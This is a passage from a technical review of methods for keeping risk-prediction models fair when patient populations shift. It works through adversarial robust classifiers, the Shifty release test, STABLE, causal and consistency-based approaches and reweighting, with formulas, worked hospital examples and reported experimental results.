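| Risk of 88% becomes | 98% | 88% | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| Risk of 5% becomes | 0.3% | 5% | 19% | 43% | 50% |

A prediction of 50% is a reasonable way to express ignorance about an outcome that affects about half of people, but for an outcome that affects 5%, it puts the patient at ten times the usual risk. Neither paper tests how this affects decisions based on a threshold, but the effect is fairly clear from the formula. A hospital that phones everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would phone nearly all patients unlike those in the training data. If most of these patients were from low-income households, the true positive rate and the false positive rate would both rise in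 that group. That may be tolerable for a phone call, but a court that used such a score would treat defendants as dangerous because the old records contained few people like them.

The same table shows the opposite error for patients who have become less common. With w at 0.5, a 5% risk falls to 0.3%, although nothing about the patient has changed. In training, θ would adjust to the weights and offset some of the error, but it cannot do so for both kinds of patient at once.

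One remedy, from Liu and Ziebart, is to let an expert use knowledge about the target to supply further totals that the adversary must match. If the hospital knows that about 5% of its current patients return, the adversary can no longer assign returns to half of the unfamiliar patients unless it lowers the rate for everyone else.

### Adding fairness to the game

The fair version of the game needs a way to measure equal opportunity without outcomes. Rezaei and colleagues use the adversary's outcomes in place of the real ones. The predictor now minimizes

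log loss + μ × (TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 0)

where both terms are averages over the target patients, with outcomes drawn from the adversary's rates. The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. It can be negative, so the penalty can push against a gap in either direction.

The denominator of each group's true positive rate is the number of people in the group who have the outcome, and the adversary could distort the rate by changing that number. A further constraint therefore fixes g₁ and g₀, the shares of the target population that belong to each group and have the outcome. These shares are unknown, so the method first fits the robust classifier without the fairness requirement and estimates them from its predictions.

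For a patient in group a, the predictor's risk p then satisfies

log(p / (1−p)) = (θ · x) / w + λₐ + kₐ · p

The constant λₐ makes the adversary match the share for that group. The constant kₐ is μ/g₁ for group 1 and −μ/g₀ for group 0. Since p is on both sides, the computer finds it by a binary search. The adversary's rate q for the same patient is

q = p / (1 − kₐ · p(1−p))

In the 2026 hospital, returning low-income patients might be 16% of all patients, and returning better-off patients 2%. With μ at 0.02, k is 0.125 for low-income patients and −1 for better-off patients. The model then gives a score of 50% to a low-income patient whose risk the adversary sets at 52%, and to a better-off patient whose risk the adversary sets at 40%. Most of the adjustment falls on the smaller group, because each of its members has a larger effect on the gap. The adjustment also leaves the scores uncalibrated,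 even against the adversary's own outcomes.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Estimate w for every source and target patient.
2. Fit the plain robust classifier and use it to estimate g₁ and g₀.
3. Choose a value of μ, and start with random θ and with λ at zero.
4. Compute p and q for every patient. Adjust θ to bring the adversary's totals closer to the real source totals, and adjust λ to bring its group shares in the target closer to g₁ and g₀. Repeat until nothing changes.
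5. Search for the μ at which the gap under the adversary's outcomes is zero.

For a fixed μ, the problem solved in steps 3 and 4 is convex, so it has a single best solution that the algorithm will reach. The procedure is simpler for demographic parity, because the penalty does not depend on outcomes and becomes an ordinary constraint on the target charts.

The estimated shares are unreliable when the outcome is rare. Suppose 250 of 1,000 target patients are of a kind that was a tenth as common in 2019, and 5% of them will return. With the risks in the table above, the plain classifier would predict that 107 of them will return, when the real number is 12 or 13. The adversary must then match that inflated figure, and the fairness penalty depends on it. A hospital with even a rough idea of how many patients return in each group would do better to enter its own figures.

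Fairness against the adversary does not guarantee fairness in the real target population. Suppose the model flags half of the unfamiliar patients in each group, and the adversary assigns every unfamiliar patient a 50% chance of returning. The true positive rate is then 50% in both groups, so the gap is zero. But if the model actually flagged 80% of the patients who returned in one group and 50% in the other, the real gap is 30 percentage points.

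The real fairness gap could be wider than the gap under the adversary's outcomes, because the adversary maximizes the log loss and the penalty together rather than the gap alone. The penalty also compares the average scores of returning patients instead of the share of them who score above a threshold, so a hospital that flags everyone above 20% could have a gap even if the adversary's outcomes were correct.

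### Tests on four datasets

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, two of them very small:

| Dataset | People | Features | Groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,167 | 10 | Race | Reoffending |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Gender | Good or bad credit |
| Drug | 1,885 | 11 | Race | Type of drug consumer |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 279 | Gender | Irregular heartbeat |

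None of these comes with a natural shift, so the researchers made one. They found the first principal component, the direction along which people's features vary most. They drew a target sample from around the middle of this direction and a source sample from a narrower bell curve shifted to one side. Each sample contained 40% of the people. They ran three strengths of shift ten times each and compared the method with six others, including importance weighting with and without a fairness constraint.

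Their method had the lowest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those ten, its prediction error was also the lowest or tied for lowest. On the German data, most of the other methods became less fair as the shift grew. On COMPAS, the standard correction of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained model to equalize true positive rates in the source data, also became less fair.

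Some of this success is weak evidence that the fairness penalty helps. On COMPAS with the larger shifts, the best μ was close to zero, and the robust classifier without any penalty did nearly as well. About half of the defendants in that dataset reoffend, so a default prediction of 50% also does little harm there. A dataset in which only 5% of people have the outcome would have been a harder and more useful test.

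The results also depend heavily on the estimates of w. The researchers estimated w from only the first two principal components and added a small constant to prevent extreme values. On the Drug data, the results with weaker shifts were very sensitive to these estimates, and two components worked much better than one. The researchers had created the shift along the first component, so the components they used were sure to include its direction, but a hospital with 279 features in its data would not know which two directions to examine.

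A later comparison was much less favourable to the method. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, ran it on four datasets, including Drug and Arrhythmia, and found it "consistently worse across the board" than their own. They attribute this to its explicit density estimates. Although they were promoting a rival method, measured equalized odds instead of equal opportunity, and produced the shift with a different formula, a hospital should still not expect the 10-out-of-12 result to hold on its own data.

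### What the alternatives need to know

Other methods use different knowledge in place of the estimate of w. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal diagram. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses ways of altering a record that don't change its outcome. Havaldar and colleagues use a few target records and a second model that learns the weights indirectly.

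| | Target data | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Features and groups | Estimates of w |
| Singh and colleagues | None | A causal graph that shows what may change |
| An and colleagues | Features and groups | Alterations that preserve outcome and group |
| Havaldar and colleagues | A few records with features and groups | How much weight to give each part of the objective |

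Singh and colleagues use a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it influences. They add a variable C for the place or time, with an arrow to everything that may differ between source and target, and then look for a set of features S that meets two conditions. The outcome must be independent of C given S, so that the same features imply the same risk everywhere. For equalized odds, S must also be independent of C given the outcome and the group, so that patients with the same outcome and group have the same distribution of these features everywhere. If a set meets both conditions, any model that uses only S has the same fairness gap in source and target, and ordinary fair training on the source is enough. Like the release test of Giguere and colleagues, this method needs no target data.

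The first test allows only covariate shift and the second allows only a within-group prevalence shift, so few shifts pass both. If the group is one of the chosen features and the prediction is imperfect, only a pure demographic shift passes, and that leaves every fairness gap unchanged at a fixed threshold. In effect, the method drops features until only a demographic shift remains. It works if the income mix changes and doctors order some blood test less often, since the hospital can leave out the test. It does not work if low-income patients become older or sicker, because age and illness are causes of readmission. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot handle shifts in direct causes of the outcome.

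When no set of features qualifies, the algorithm returns no model. This safeguard is sensible, but it protects a hospital only if its graph is correct, and nobody can test the assumptions for equalized odds without outcomes from the target. Singh and colleagues advise drawing the graph conservatively and omitting an arrow only with good evidence.

The researchers tested the method on predicting acute kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They reduced the share of women in the source data from 40% to 25% and deleted a blood test from half of the target records. A model that left out this test and included a fairness constraint had a 47% smaller violation of equalized odds in the target data, while its precision-recall score fell by only 0.8%. The researchers had created the shift, so they knew which feature to leave out. In a separate simulation of flu diagnosis, a model that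 adapted to the shift without a fairness constraint became more accurate but much less fair.

An and colleagues start with a model that is fair in the source and use it to label the target records. They keep only the confident labels, then train the model to give the same answer when a record is slightly altered, such as when a photograph of a face is cropped or its colour is changed. Ordinary training of this kind favours groups on which the model is already confident, so their method gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome with few confident labels.

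They tested it on two collections of face photographs, where the task was to classify gender and the groups were defined by race:

| | Source accuracy | Source gap | Target accuracy | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair training only | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| With ordinary consistency training | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| With balanced consistency training | 96.1% | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

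Equalized odds gaps are in percentage points. The balanced version reduced the gap by about two fifths, but it was still more than twice as large as in the source.

An accompanying theorem bounds the gap by

2/(c−1) × (γ + μ + c · R)

Here c measures how well the alterations connect the members of each group, and must exceed 3. γ is the most that the initial model's error rates may differ between groups, μ is the largest share of records on which the new model may disagree with the initial one, and R is the largest share of any group whose label changes when the record is altered. With c = 5, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.1 and R = 0.02, the gap is at most 12.5 points. But γ covers errors in source and target together, so the hospital would need target outcomes to compute it.

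A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes records with different outcomes never look alike. That is plausible for photographs, but two patients with the same chart can have different outcomes, which is why risk scores exist. The theorem therefore does not apply to predicting readmission, default or rearrest. The method can still help. When An and colleagues used it to train an income model on Californian census data and then applied the model in other states, fairness improved in most of them. The benefit was limited because a row of numbers has no good equivalent of cropping an image, so they could only add random noise.

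**A few target records.** Havaldar and colleagues minimize three things at once: the loss on the source, the model's uncertainty on the target, and the difference between the groups' internal representations in the target. The uncertainty counts most for charts that are rare in the source. Its weight is e^(−1/w), which is 0.90 for a chart ten times as common in the target and 0.37 for one that is equally common in both. They prove that

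target loss ≤ source loss + ε × (weighted uncertainty on the target)

where ε is the largest ratio of a true probability to the predicted one. Their sample-size bound does not depend on the variance of w, which is a real advantage over importance weighting. The cost is hidden in ε. If the model gives a patient a 1% risk and the true risk is 20%, ε is at least 20, and the hospital cannot know this without outcomes. In practice the researchers treat ε as a setting to tune.

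Their method pushes the scores of unfamiliar patients towards 0 or 100%, whereas the robust classifier moves them to 50%. Neither approach has outcomes for these patients to learn from, so the success of each depends on whether the patterns in the source data happen to hold for them. This may partly explain why the two groups of researchers report such different results.

The fairness term can conflict with equalized odds. If the representations are distributed alike in both groups, the model satisfies demographic parity, which is incompatible with equalized odds when prevalence differs. Over 50 runs on four datasets with artificial shifts, Havaldar and colleagues nevertheless found that their method's equalized-odds gap was typically 1.3 to 2 times smaller than that of other methods at the same accuracy. They also tested shifts that affect only one group, as when a clinic for low-income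 patients closes, and again found better trade-offs on most datasets. On the Drug data, the error of two importance-weighted methods varied up to 20 to 40 times as much between runs as their method's, an instability that the theory predicts.

### Newer work

Recent methods have mostly changed the assumption about the shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) allows the share of each combination of group and outcome to change and predicts outcomes for unlabelled target data, but it is designed for accuracy, not fairness. Asiaee and Aryan use the same two kinds of data under a within-group prevalence shift, and adjust an existing model's thresholds instead of training a new model.

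*Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (2026) trains a model to be robust to a range of shifts and penalizes the covariance between group and score. At every strength of shift tested, its fairness measure varied least relative to accuracy, though a stable gap could still be large. The penalty can be calculated without outcomes because it targets equal treatment regardless of outcome, so it avoids the problem of unknown outcomes rather than solving it.

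## Can fairness be guaranteed when only group proportions change?

Training a model for a target population requires at least some of that population's records. A hospital that has to choose a model before its 2026 patients arrive has only its old data and perhaps a forecast of how the mix of patients will change. If nothing changes within each group, this information can be enough for a fairness guarantee. Shifty, a procedure by Giguere and colleagues, provides such a guarantee by testing a model before releasing it.

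Shifty is most useful when the groups whose shares change are not the groups the hospital compares, as in the earlier example, where a new racial mix raised women's false positive rate from 20% to 26%. If the groups are the same and the threshold is fixed, an ordinary fairness test on the 2019 data is enough.

### Train, test, then release or refuse

The hospital describes unfairness as

g = E[H ∣ ξ] − τ

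where H is the quantity to average, ξ is a condition that picks out the people to average over, and τ is the limit. For a limit of 30% on women's false positive rate, H is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 otherwise, ξ is "a woman who does not return", and τ is 0.3. The model is unfair if g is above zero. The hospital also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of releasing an unfair model, and enters a range for each race's share of future patients. Shifty then works as follows:

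1. Split the source data into two halves.
2. Train a candidate model on the first half.
3. Use the second half to compute a number that is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no smaller than g in the target population.
4. Release the model if that number is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The two halves have to be separate because training favours models that look fair on the training records, and sometimes they look fair only by chance. A model like that would look fair again if it were tested on the same records.

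The guarantee depends only on the last two steps, so the candidate can come from any training method. A candidate trained purely for accuracy would often fail the test, so Giguere and colleagues penalize models that seem likely to fail. They also mean to minimize the highest error rate over the range of possible mixes, but their printed formula uses the lowest. Following the printed formula could produce a worse candidate, but it can't invalidate the test.

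A hospital could also run just the test on a model it has bought, provided the vendor never used the test records. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that Seldonian algorithms, the family that includes Shifty, can certify the models they return but can't regulate an existing model from someone else. Conformal methods can, but they limit the expected loss only on average, not with high probability.

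### Weighting the old patients

Let T be the attribute whose mix changes, here race. Giguere and colleagues assume that the features, outcomes and sexes of the patients within each race keep the same joint distribution. With a prime for the target, the average that the hospital wants is then

E′[H ∣ ξ] = Σₜ E′[H ∣ ξ, T=t] · P′(T=t ∣ ξ)
= Σₜ E[H ∣ ξ, T=t] · P′(T=t ∣ ξ)
= Σₜ E[H ∣ ξ, T=t] · P(T=t ∣ ξ) · φ(t)
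= E[φ(T) · H ∣ ξ]

where φ(t) = P′(T=t ∣ ξ) / P(T=t ∣ ξ). The second line uses the assumption, and the third multiplies and divides by P(T=t ∣ ξ). The final line is an average over source patients only, with each patient counted φ times. By Bayes' rule, if race t makes up a share pₜ of the source and qₜ of the target,

φ(t) = (qₜ / pₜ) × P(ξ) / P′(ξ)

The first factor is the race's new proportion divided by its old one. The second is the same for every race and corrects for a change in how many people meet the condition ξ.

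In the race-and-sex example, the racial mix goes from 50/50 to 20/80, with the same sex ratio and prevalence in both races. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the hospital can calculate the 2026 false positive rate for women from its 2019 patients as 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.26. If instead 10% of women of race 1 and 30% of women of race 2 return, the second factor is 0.80/0.74, the weights become 0.43 and 1.73, and the rate is 0.25.

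The hospital has only a sample, so Shifty adds a margin for error. The version in the experiments uses Student's t-test, which gives

upper bound = weighted average + t-quantile × standard deviation / √n

With 1,000 non-returning women in the test half and δ at 5%, this is 26% + 3% = 29%, so the model passes with a limit of 30% and fails with a limit of 28%.

Weighting loses some information. The average squared weight is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.36, so by the usual rule of thumb 1,000 source patients provide about as much information as 735 target patients. For this rate, the 1,000 women provide only about as much as 590, because most of the flagged women are of race 2 and have the large weight.

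### When the new proportions are only roughly known

Few hospitals could forecast their exact racial mix. If a hospital expects race 2 to make up between 50% and 80% of its patients, Shifty searches that range for the mix with the highest upper bound and tests the model against it. In this example, the worst mix is 80% race 2.

The test needs no extra margin for checking the infinitely many mixes in the range, because only one of them will occur. The bound for that mix is valid with probability 1 − δ, and the highest bound in the range is at least as large.

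The proof does not require T to be a demographic attribute. If the hospital lets T be the combination of income group and outcome, the assumption becomes that patients with the same income group and outcome look the same as before. The hospital can then enter a range for each of the four combinations and get a guarantee that covers shifts in prevalence within income groups.

### Comparing two groups takes more data

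A fairness gap is the difference between two averages, each taken over different patients. Shifty therefore computes an interval for each average, dividing δ between them, and finds the largest gap consistent with both intervals. With 1,000 non-returning patients of each sex, women's false positive rate would be 26% ± 4 points and men's 20% ± 3.4 points, so the largest gap would be 13.4 points, although the real one is 6. To pass a limit of 10 points, the hospital would need about 3,500 such patients of each sex in the test half and the same number for training.

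This is more cautious than necessary. An interval for the difference itself would give a limit of about 11 points with the same 1,000 patients of each sex. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals can be too wide because the method ignores how the averages depend on each other, and they suggest improving this. Their approach has the advantage of accepting almost any formula built from such averages, including several constraints at once.

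### How often it fails and how often it refuses

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets:

| | Adult (US census, 1994) | Brazilian students |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 48,842 | 43,303 |
| Outcome | Income above $50,000 | Grade average above 3.0 |
| Groups compared | Black and White people | Women and men |
| Mix that changes | Sex | Race, in five groups |
| Known shift | One sex falls from 32% to 15% | One race rises from 0.6% to 30% |

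Each experiment used training sets of different sizes, up to 50,000 or 60,000 records, and ran 25 trials with δ at 5%. In the tests with an unknown shift, Shifty received a range of group proportions, and each model was judged on the worst mix within that range.

In every setting, Shifty released a model that was unfair after the shift in fewer than 5% of trials. Twenty-five trials are too few to confirm a 5% limit in any one setting, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have a 7% chance of no failures. The same result in every setting is much better evidence. Seldonian algorithms that don't account for the shift produced models that were fair on the source population but often unfair after the shift.

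Some of the other comparisons overstate Shifty's advantage. RFLearn, a method designed for covariate shift, failed in every trial on the Adult data, but its demographic parity gap after the shift averaged 6.75 points against a limit of 5, which a hospital might well accept. Two of the other methods were not designed for all of the fairness measures in the test.

On the Adult data, Shifty usually returned a model. It matched the accuracy of the ordinary Seldonian algorithms and came close to the most accurate methods when it had enough data. On the Brazilian data, it returned models for the two measures that compare flagging rates, but mostly returned "No Solution Found" for the three that compare error rates. The limits there were 5 or 10 points, and every other method returned unfair models more than 5% of the time. In both datasets, Shifty returned "No Solution Found" more often when it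 had only a range of possible group proportions.

The weights help explain the difference between the datasets. In the known Adult shift, the average squared weight is about 1.14, so weighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly. In the Brazilian shift, each student from the one race whose share grows counts 50 times, and the average squared weight is about 15.5, so 30,000 test records provide only as much information as about 1,900 unweighted ones. Measures of error rates have even less data because they use only the students with one of the two outcomes. The paper's statement that refusals are rare in practice holds for moderate shifts and loose limits.

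Giguere and colleagues created all these shifts by resampling, so the data within each group stayed fixed by design. Their experiments test whether the procedure works when its assumption holds, but they don't measure how often it holds.

### Two reproductions

Two teams repeated the experiments in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, spent 80 hours of computing time on the original experiments and found that Shifty reliably kept its fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that it does so without losing accuracy. A fair comparison was difficult because the methods used different kinds of classifier and different optimizers. Some settings in the published code also differed from those in the paper. Buchner and colleagues doubted that Shifty works with every type of model in practice, because the code trains models by an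 evolutionary search that takes more time and data than gradient-based training.

Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added a new dataset and a different classifier to the original tests of Shifty. According to the summary published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fair methods. They did not find enough evidence that more training data stops Shifty from refusing to return a model. This matters to a hospital because collecting more data is the obvious response to a refusal.

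*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) gave Shifty the exact target distribution and had it choose among candidates trained on the original data with FairBatch, an existing fair training method. The models Shifty selected were fairer than those from FairBatch alone, but retraining on adjusted data produced still fairer models with similar or higher accuracy. A hospital could combine the two approaches by training candidates on adjusted data and then putting them through Shifty's test.

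### STABLE: keeping the flagging rate steady

Taturyan and colleagues, who define a model as fair if its overall flagging rate does not depend on the mix of groups, have turned that definition into a training method called STABLE. It doesn't need a forecast of the new mix. The hospital chooses a target rate t, such as the flagging rate of its ordinary model. STABLE draws 30 possible group shares at random, trains a logistic regression weighted to each, and looks for the most accurate blend of these models that satisfies

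average over group shares π of (flagging rate at π − t)² ≤ ε²

This average equals the variance of the flagging rate plus the squared distance between its mean and t. Because the flagging rate is a straight line in π whose slope is the demographic parity gap, a small variance means a small gap. With high probability, the flagging rate at every share π′ in the chosen range then satisfies

|flagging rate at π′ − t| ≤ (ε + sampling terms) × (1 + |π′ − m| / s)

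where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the shares used in training. If those are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, s is 0.26. With ε at 0.01 and very large samples, the gap is at most 3.8 points and the flagging rate stays within 2.7 points of the target for any mix in the range. A version for equal opportunity controls the overall true positive rate in the same way.

In STABLE, the groups whose shares change are the same groups the model has to treat alike. A demographic shift wouldn't change the gap between them anyway, so the theorem adds control of the overall rate, which gives the hospital a predictable number of phone calls. STABLE doesn't address fairness between women and men when the racial mix changes. Shifty can also limit the workload, but only if the hospital adds a limit on the flagging rate as a constraint.

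The methods also differ when the constraint is hard to meet. STABLE blends models, including one that flags everybody and one that flags nobody, so some blend always meets the constraint. In cases where Shifty would return no model, STABLE can return something close to a lottery, in which every patient has about the same chance of a call.

Taturyan and colleagues trained both methods on 80,000 Californians to predict income and tested them in 11 other states, with a limit of 1 point on the gap between racial groups. These are the results for demographic parity, with gaps in percentage points:

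| | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Largest distance from target rate in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

STABLE did best on accuracy and on the flagging rate, but its average gap was five times the limit. The states differ in more than their racial mix, so the theorem did not cover this test. Shifty was the only one of the three within the limit, apparently because it flagged almost nobody.

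The size of Shifty's intervals would explain this. Shifty needs roughly 48,000 test records in each group to certify a gap of at most 1 point for a perfectly fair model that flags 40% of people, and the test half here had only 40,000 records in total. A model that flags nobody has no variance and passes easily. A hospital that uses Shifty should therefore also require a minimum true positive rate to exclude such models.

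On the Adult and COMPAS data, Shifty again had small gaps but poor accuracy, close to 50% on COMPAS. At some limits on the gap, it returned no model in up to 5 of 10 runs, and Taturyan and colleagues left those runs out of the averages. They set limits as low as half a point, whereas Giguere and colleagues allowed a gap of 5 points in demographic parity on the Adult data. The stricter limits largely explain why the two papers give such different impressions of Shifty.

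### Failures that give no warning

Shifty returns no model when it has too little data or when no candidate meets the limits. It cannot detect when the hospital's description of the shift is wrong, and in that case it releases the model as usual.

The guarantee assumes that only group proportions change, so it can fail when something changes within a group. Suppose the model passed with a limit of 30% on women's false positive rate. The racial mix then changes exactly as forecast, but new laboratory equipment raises the false positive rate for women of race 2 from 30% to 36%. The overall rate for women is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 36% = 30.8%, which is over the limit. The same can happen if the hospital enters race as the shifting attribute and the patients' ages change too. Even a change in the sex ratio within one race violates the assumption. Real populations often change within groups, so this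 is the guarantee's most serious weakness.

**A mix outside the range.** The paper's own settings show how easily the group mix could fall outside the specified range. In the Adult tests with an unknown shift, the range for the smaller sex was 16.2% to 66.1%, but its share in the known shift was 15%. One of the Brazilian groups had a share of 60%, just below its minimum of 61%. These were separate experiments, so the results are unaffected, but a hospital that had entered those ranges would have had no guarantee for those shifts. A hospital can check the mix as soon as the new patients arrive, without waiting for outcomes.

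Every group must appear in the source, because the weight divides by the group's share of it. The theorem as printed requires only that each share be at least zero, which is always true, but it should require each share to be above zero. If patients start to arrive from a new group that the hospital never listed, its certificate applies only to a population without them.

Shifty's bound can fail too often when a group is nearly missing from the source data. The t-test is exact only for data that follow a bell curve, and flags are zeros and ones. This hardly matters with moderate weights and thousands of patients. But suppose a group makes up 0.2% of the source and 30% of the target, and the model flags 10% of women in every group. A test half with 5,000 women contains about 10 from the small group, and there is a 35% chance that the model flags none of them. Shifty then estimates the group's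 flagging rate as zero, with no uncertainty, and puts the upper bound for all women at about 7.5% when the real rate is 10%. The bound fails at least 35% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Giguere and colleagues recommend exact intervals when data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for any bounded data if the weights are known, but it is wider. In the race-and-sex example, it would raise the upper bound from 29% to 32%. With a weight of 150, as in the small group here, the interval would be too wide to be useful.

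The certificate applies to a fixed decision rule. If the hospital phones the 10% of patients with the highest scores, a new mix of groups changes the cut-off score, so the certificate no longer covers the rule in use.

After a refusal, staff may adjust the model and try again. If they test ten candidates on the same records with δ at 5%, the chance of releasing an unfair one could be as high as 50%. They can prevent this by setting the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ by that number. With ten attempts, δ is 0.5% for each, which makes each attempt harder to pass.

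Even with a single attempt, the share of released models that are unfair can exceed δ, because refusals count as fair. A refusal also does not make the hospital's decisions fair, because staff still have to decide whom to phone and may go back to an older score that nobody has tested.

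## Does enforcing fairness help under-represented groups?

Shifty and STABLE treat fairness as a requirement a model must meet. Some researchers also hope that a fairness constraint will make a model more accurate by compensating for training data that under-represents a group. Consider a hospital whose training records are 90% from better-off patients and 10% from low-income patients, although it will treat equal numbers of both. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the records, so the resulting model may make many errors on low-income patients if that means slightly fewer on the others. A constraint that forces equal error in both groups prevents this. The hospital could instead give its low-income records more weight, or train for whichever group has the highest error.

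### When skewed proportions do harm

The 90/10 split does little harm if the features predict the outcome the same way in both groups, because a rule learned from better-off patients then also works for the others. It also does little harm if the model uses income and has plenty of records from each group, because it can then learn a separate rule for each. The split does harm when one formula has to serve groups that need different ones, or when the small group has too few records to learn from.

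In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens by deleting a disadvantaged group's records from the training data, but not the test data, in eight settings, including COMPAS and a set of chest X-rays. Deleting 80% of the group's records changed the gap in true positive rates by at most 3 percentage points. Deleting all of them raised the gap between men and women on the Adult income data from 8 points to 21, but changed the gap by no more than 7 points in the other seven settings.

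Wrongly recorded outcomes in the training data did more damage. When the researchers recorded a fifth of the group's positive cases as negative, the gap again rose from 8 points to 21 on the Adult data, and from 1 to 9 on the X-rays. A hospital whose data has skewed proportions should therefore check whether they affect its model before trying to correct them.

### The break-even point

Maity and colleagues describe a model by its "risk profile", a list of its average loss in each group. ("Risk" here means the model's loss, not a patient's chance of readmission.) They assume this profile stays fixed, so a model's overall loss in the target depends only on the profile and the group shares. They first study risk parity, a constraint that requires the same average loss in every group.

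Suppose ordinary training gives an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and training under the constraint gives 18% for both. If the majority makes up a share m of the target, the overall error without the constraint is 0.10m + 0.30(1−m). This equals 18% when

m = (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.6

| Majority share of the target | Error without constraint | Error with constraint |
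|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 18% |
| 60% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 24% | 18% |

The constraint reduces overall accuracy if the majority makes up more than 60% of the target, and improves it if the majority makes up less. The majority must make up at least 60% of the training data, since otherwise ordinary training would have produced the constrained model. So the constraint can improve overall accuracy only if the minority is more common in the target than in the training data, by enough to bring the majority's share below 60%.

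Whatever the mix, the constraint cuts the minority's error from 30% to 18% and raises the majority's from 10% to 18%. But a constraint helps no one if the minority's records are so poor that no model could get its error below 30%. The only way to equalize the errors is then to raise the majority's to 30%. In that case the break-even share is zero, and the constraint reduces accuracy in every mix that includes the majority.

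### When the constraint finds the best model

Maity and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem, showing exactly when training with a fairness constraint on skewed data produces the best possible model for the target population. The key assumption is that this best model is fair.

A model that satisfies risk parity has the same error in every group, so it has that error in any mix of groups. All such models therefore rank in the same order in the source and the target. If the best model for the target satisfies risk parity, it is also the best of these models in the source, and constrained training finds it however skewed the group proportions are.

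Equalized odds needs more. If a model misses a share u of positive cases and wrongly flags a share v of negative ones in both groups, its overall error is

prevalence × u + (1 − prevalence) × v

The ranking is therefore sure to stay the same only if overall prevalence does. Even a pure demographic shift can change overall prevalence. In the running example, it rises from 15% to 18% when the low-income share goes from 50% to 80%.

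A change in prevalence can make the constraint backfire even when the best model for the target is fair. Maity and colleagues show this with a geometric example, and the invented figures below have the same structure. The groups are equal in size and have equal prevalence, and the hospital can choose among three models:

| | Positives missed | Negatives flagged | Error at 20% prevalence (source) | Error at 50% prevalence (target) |
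|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair model A | 10% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Fair model B | 40% | 5% | 12% | 22.5% |
| Unfair model C (average of both groups) | 30% | 7% | 11.6% | 18.5% |

Model A is best for the target. Constrained training on the source picks B because it is the better of the two fair models there. Ordinary training picks C, which is worse than A for the target but better than B.

The full theorem also covers shifts whose effect the fairness constraint only partly removes. It splits the shift into a part that cannot change the ranking of fair models and a remainder. Recovery works exactly when the remainder is too small to stop the best target model from ranking first. The first part can be very large without preventing recovery, but the constraint gives no protection against the remainder.

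### Tests on simulated and real data

Maity and colleagues simulated target data in which each combination of group and outcome made up a quarter. They then shrank one group's share of the training data from half to as little as 2%, keeping both outcomes equally common. Over 100 runs, the accuracy of a model with an equalized odds constraint hardly changed on the target data. An unconstrained model was consistently less accurate, and its accuracy fell to about 75% with the most skewed training data because it misclassified one whole combination of group and outcome.

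They also predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data for four groups defined by sex and race. To create a target, they resampled the test records so that the four groups were equally common and the overall outcome rate stayed the same. These are the average accuracies over 100 splits:

| | Balanced target | Original, skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| With equalized odds constraint | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Without constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |

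The constraint raised performance by 1.8 points in the target and lowered it by 0.8 points on data like the training data. On the Adult data, the gain and the loss were both 0.4 points. The pattern fits the theory, but the experiment can't show whether a simpler correction would have done as well, because the unconstrained model had learned from the wrong proportions, uncorrected.

### Correcting the proportions first

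Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that this kind of comparison can credit fairness with a gain that really comes from correcting the proportions. Suppose that in the break-even example the hospital could also get a model with errors of 13% and 20%, by giving each group the weight it will have in the target:

| | Majority error | Minority error | Overall at 90/10 | Overall at 50/50 |
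|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Reweighted training | 13% | 20% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Equal errors | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

In a 50/50 target population, the constraint seems to improve accuracy by 2 points if the hospital compares it with ordinary training, but it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points compared with the reweighted model. Relative to the reweighted model, the constraint reduces the minority's error from 20% to 18% and raises the majority's by 5 points.

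Like any importance weighting, full reweighting can make a model depend heavily on a few records. With 100 low-income records and 900 others, each low-income record counts 5 times and each of the others 0.56 times. Let λ be the share of the total weight that the minority gets, π and π′ its shares of the training data and the target, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of minority and majority records. Asiaee and Aryan show that the model's expected loss in the target exceeds the best possible loss by at most

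C₁ · (λ − π′)² + C₂ · (λ²/n₁ + (1−λ)²/n₀)

The first term is the cost of training for the wrong mix, and the second is the cost of having a limited sample. The λ that minimizes the sum lies between the two shares:

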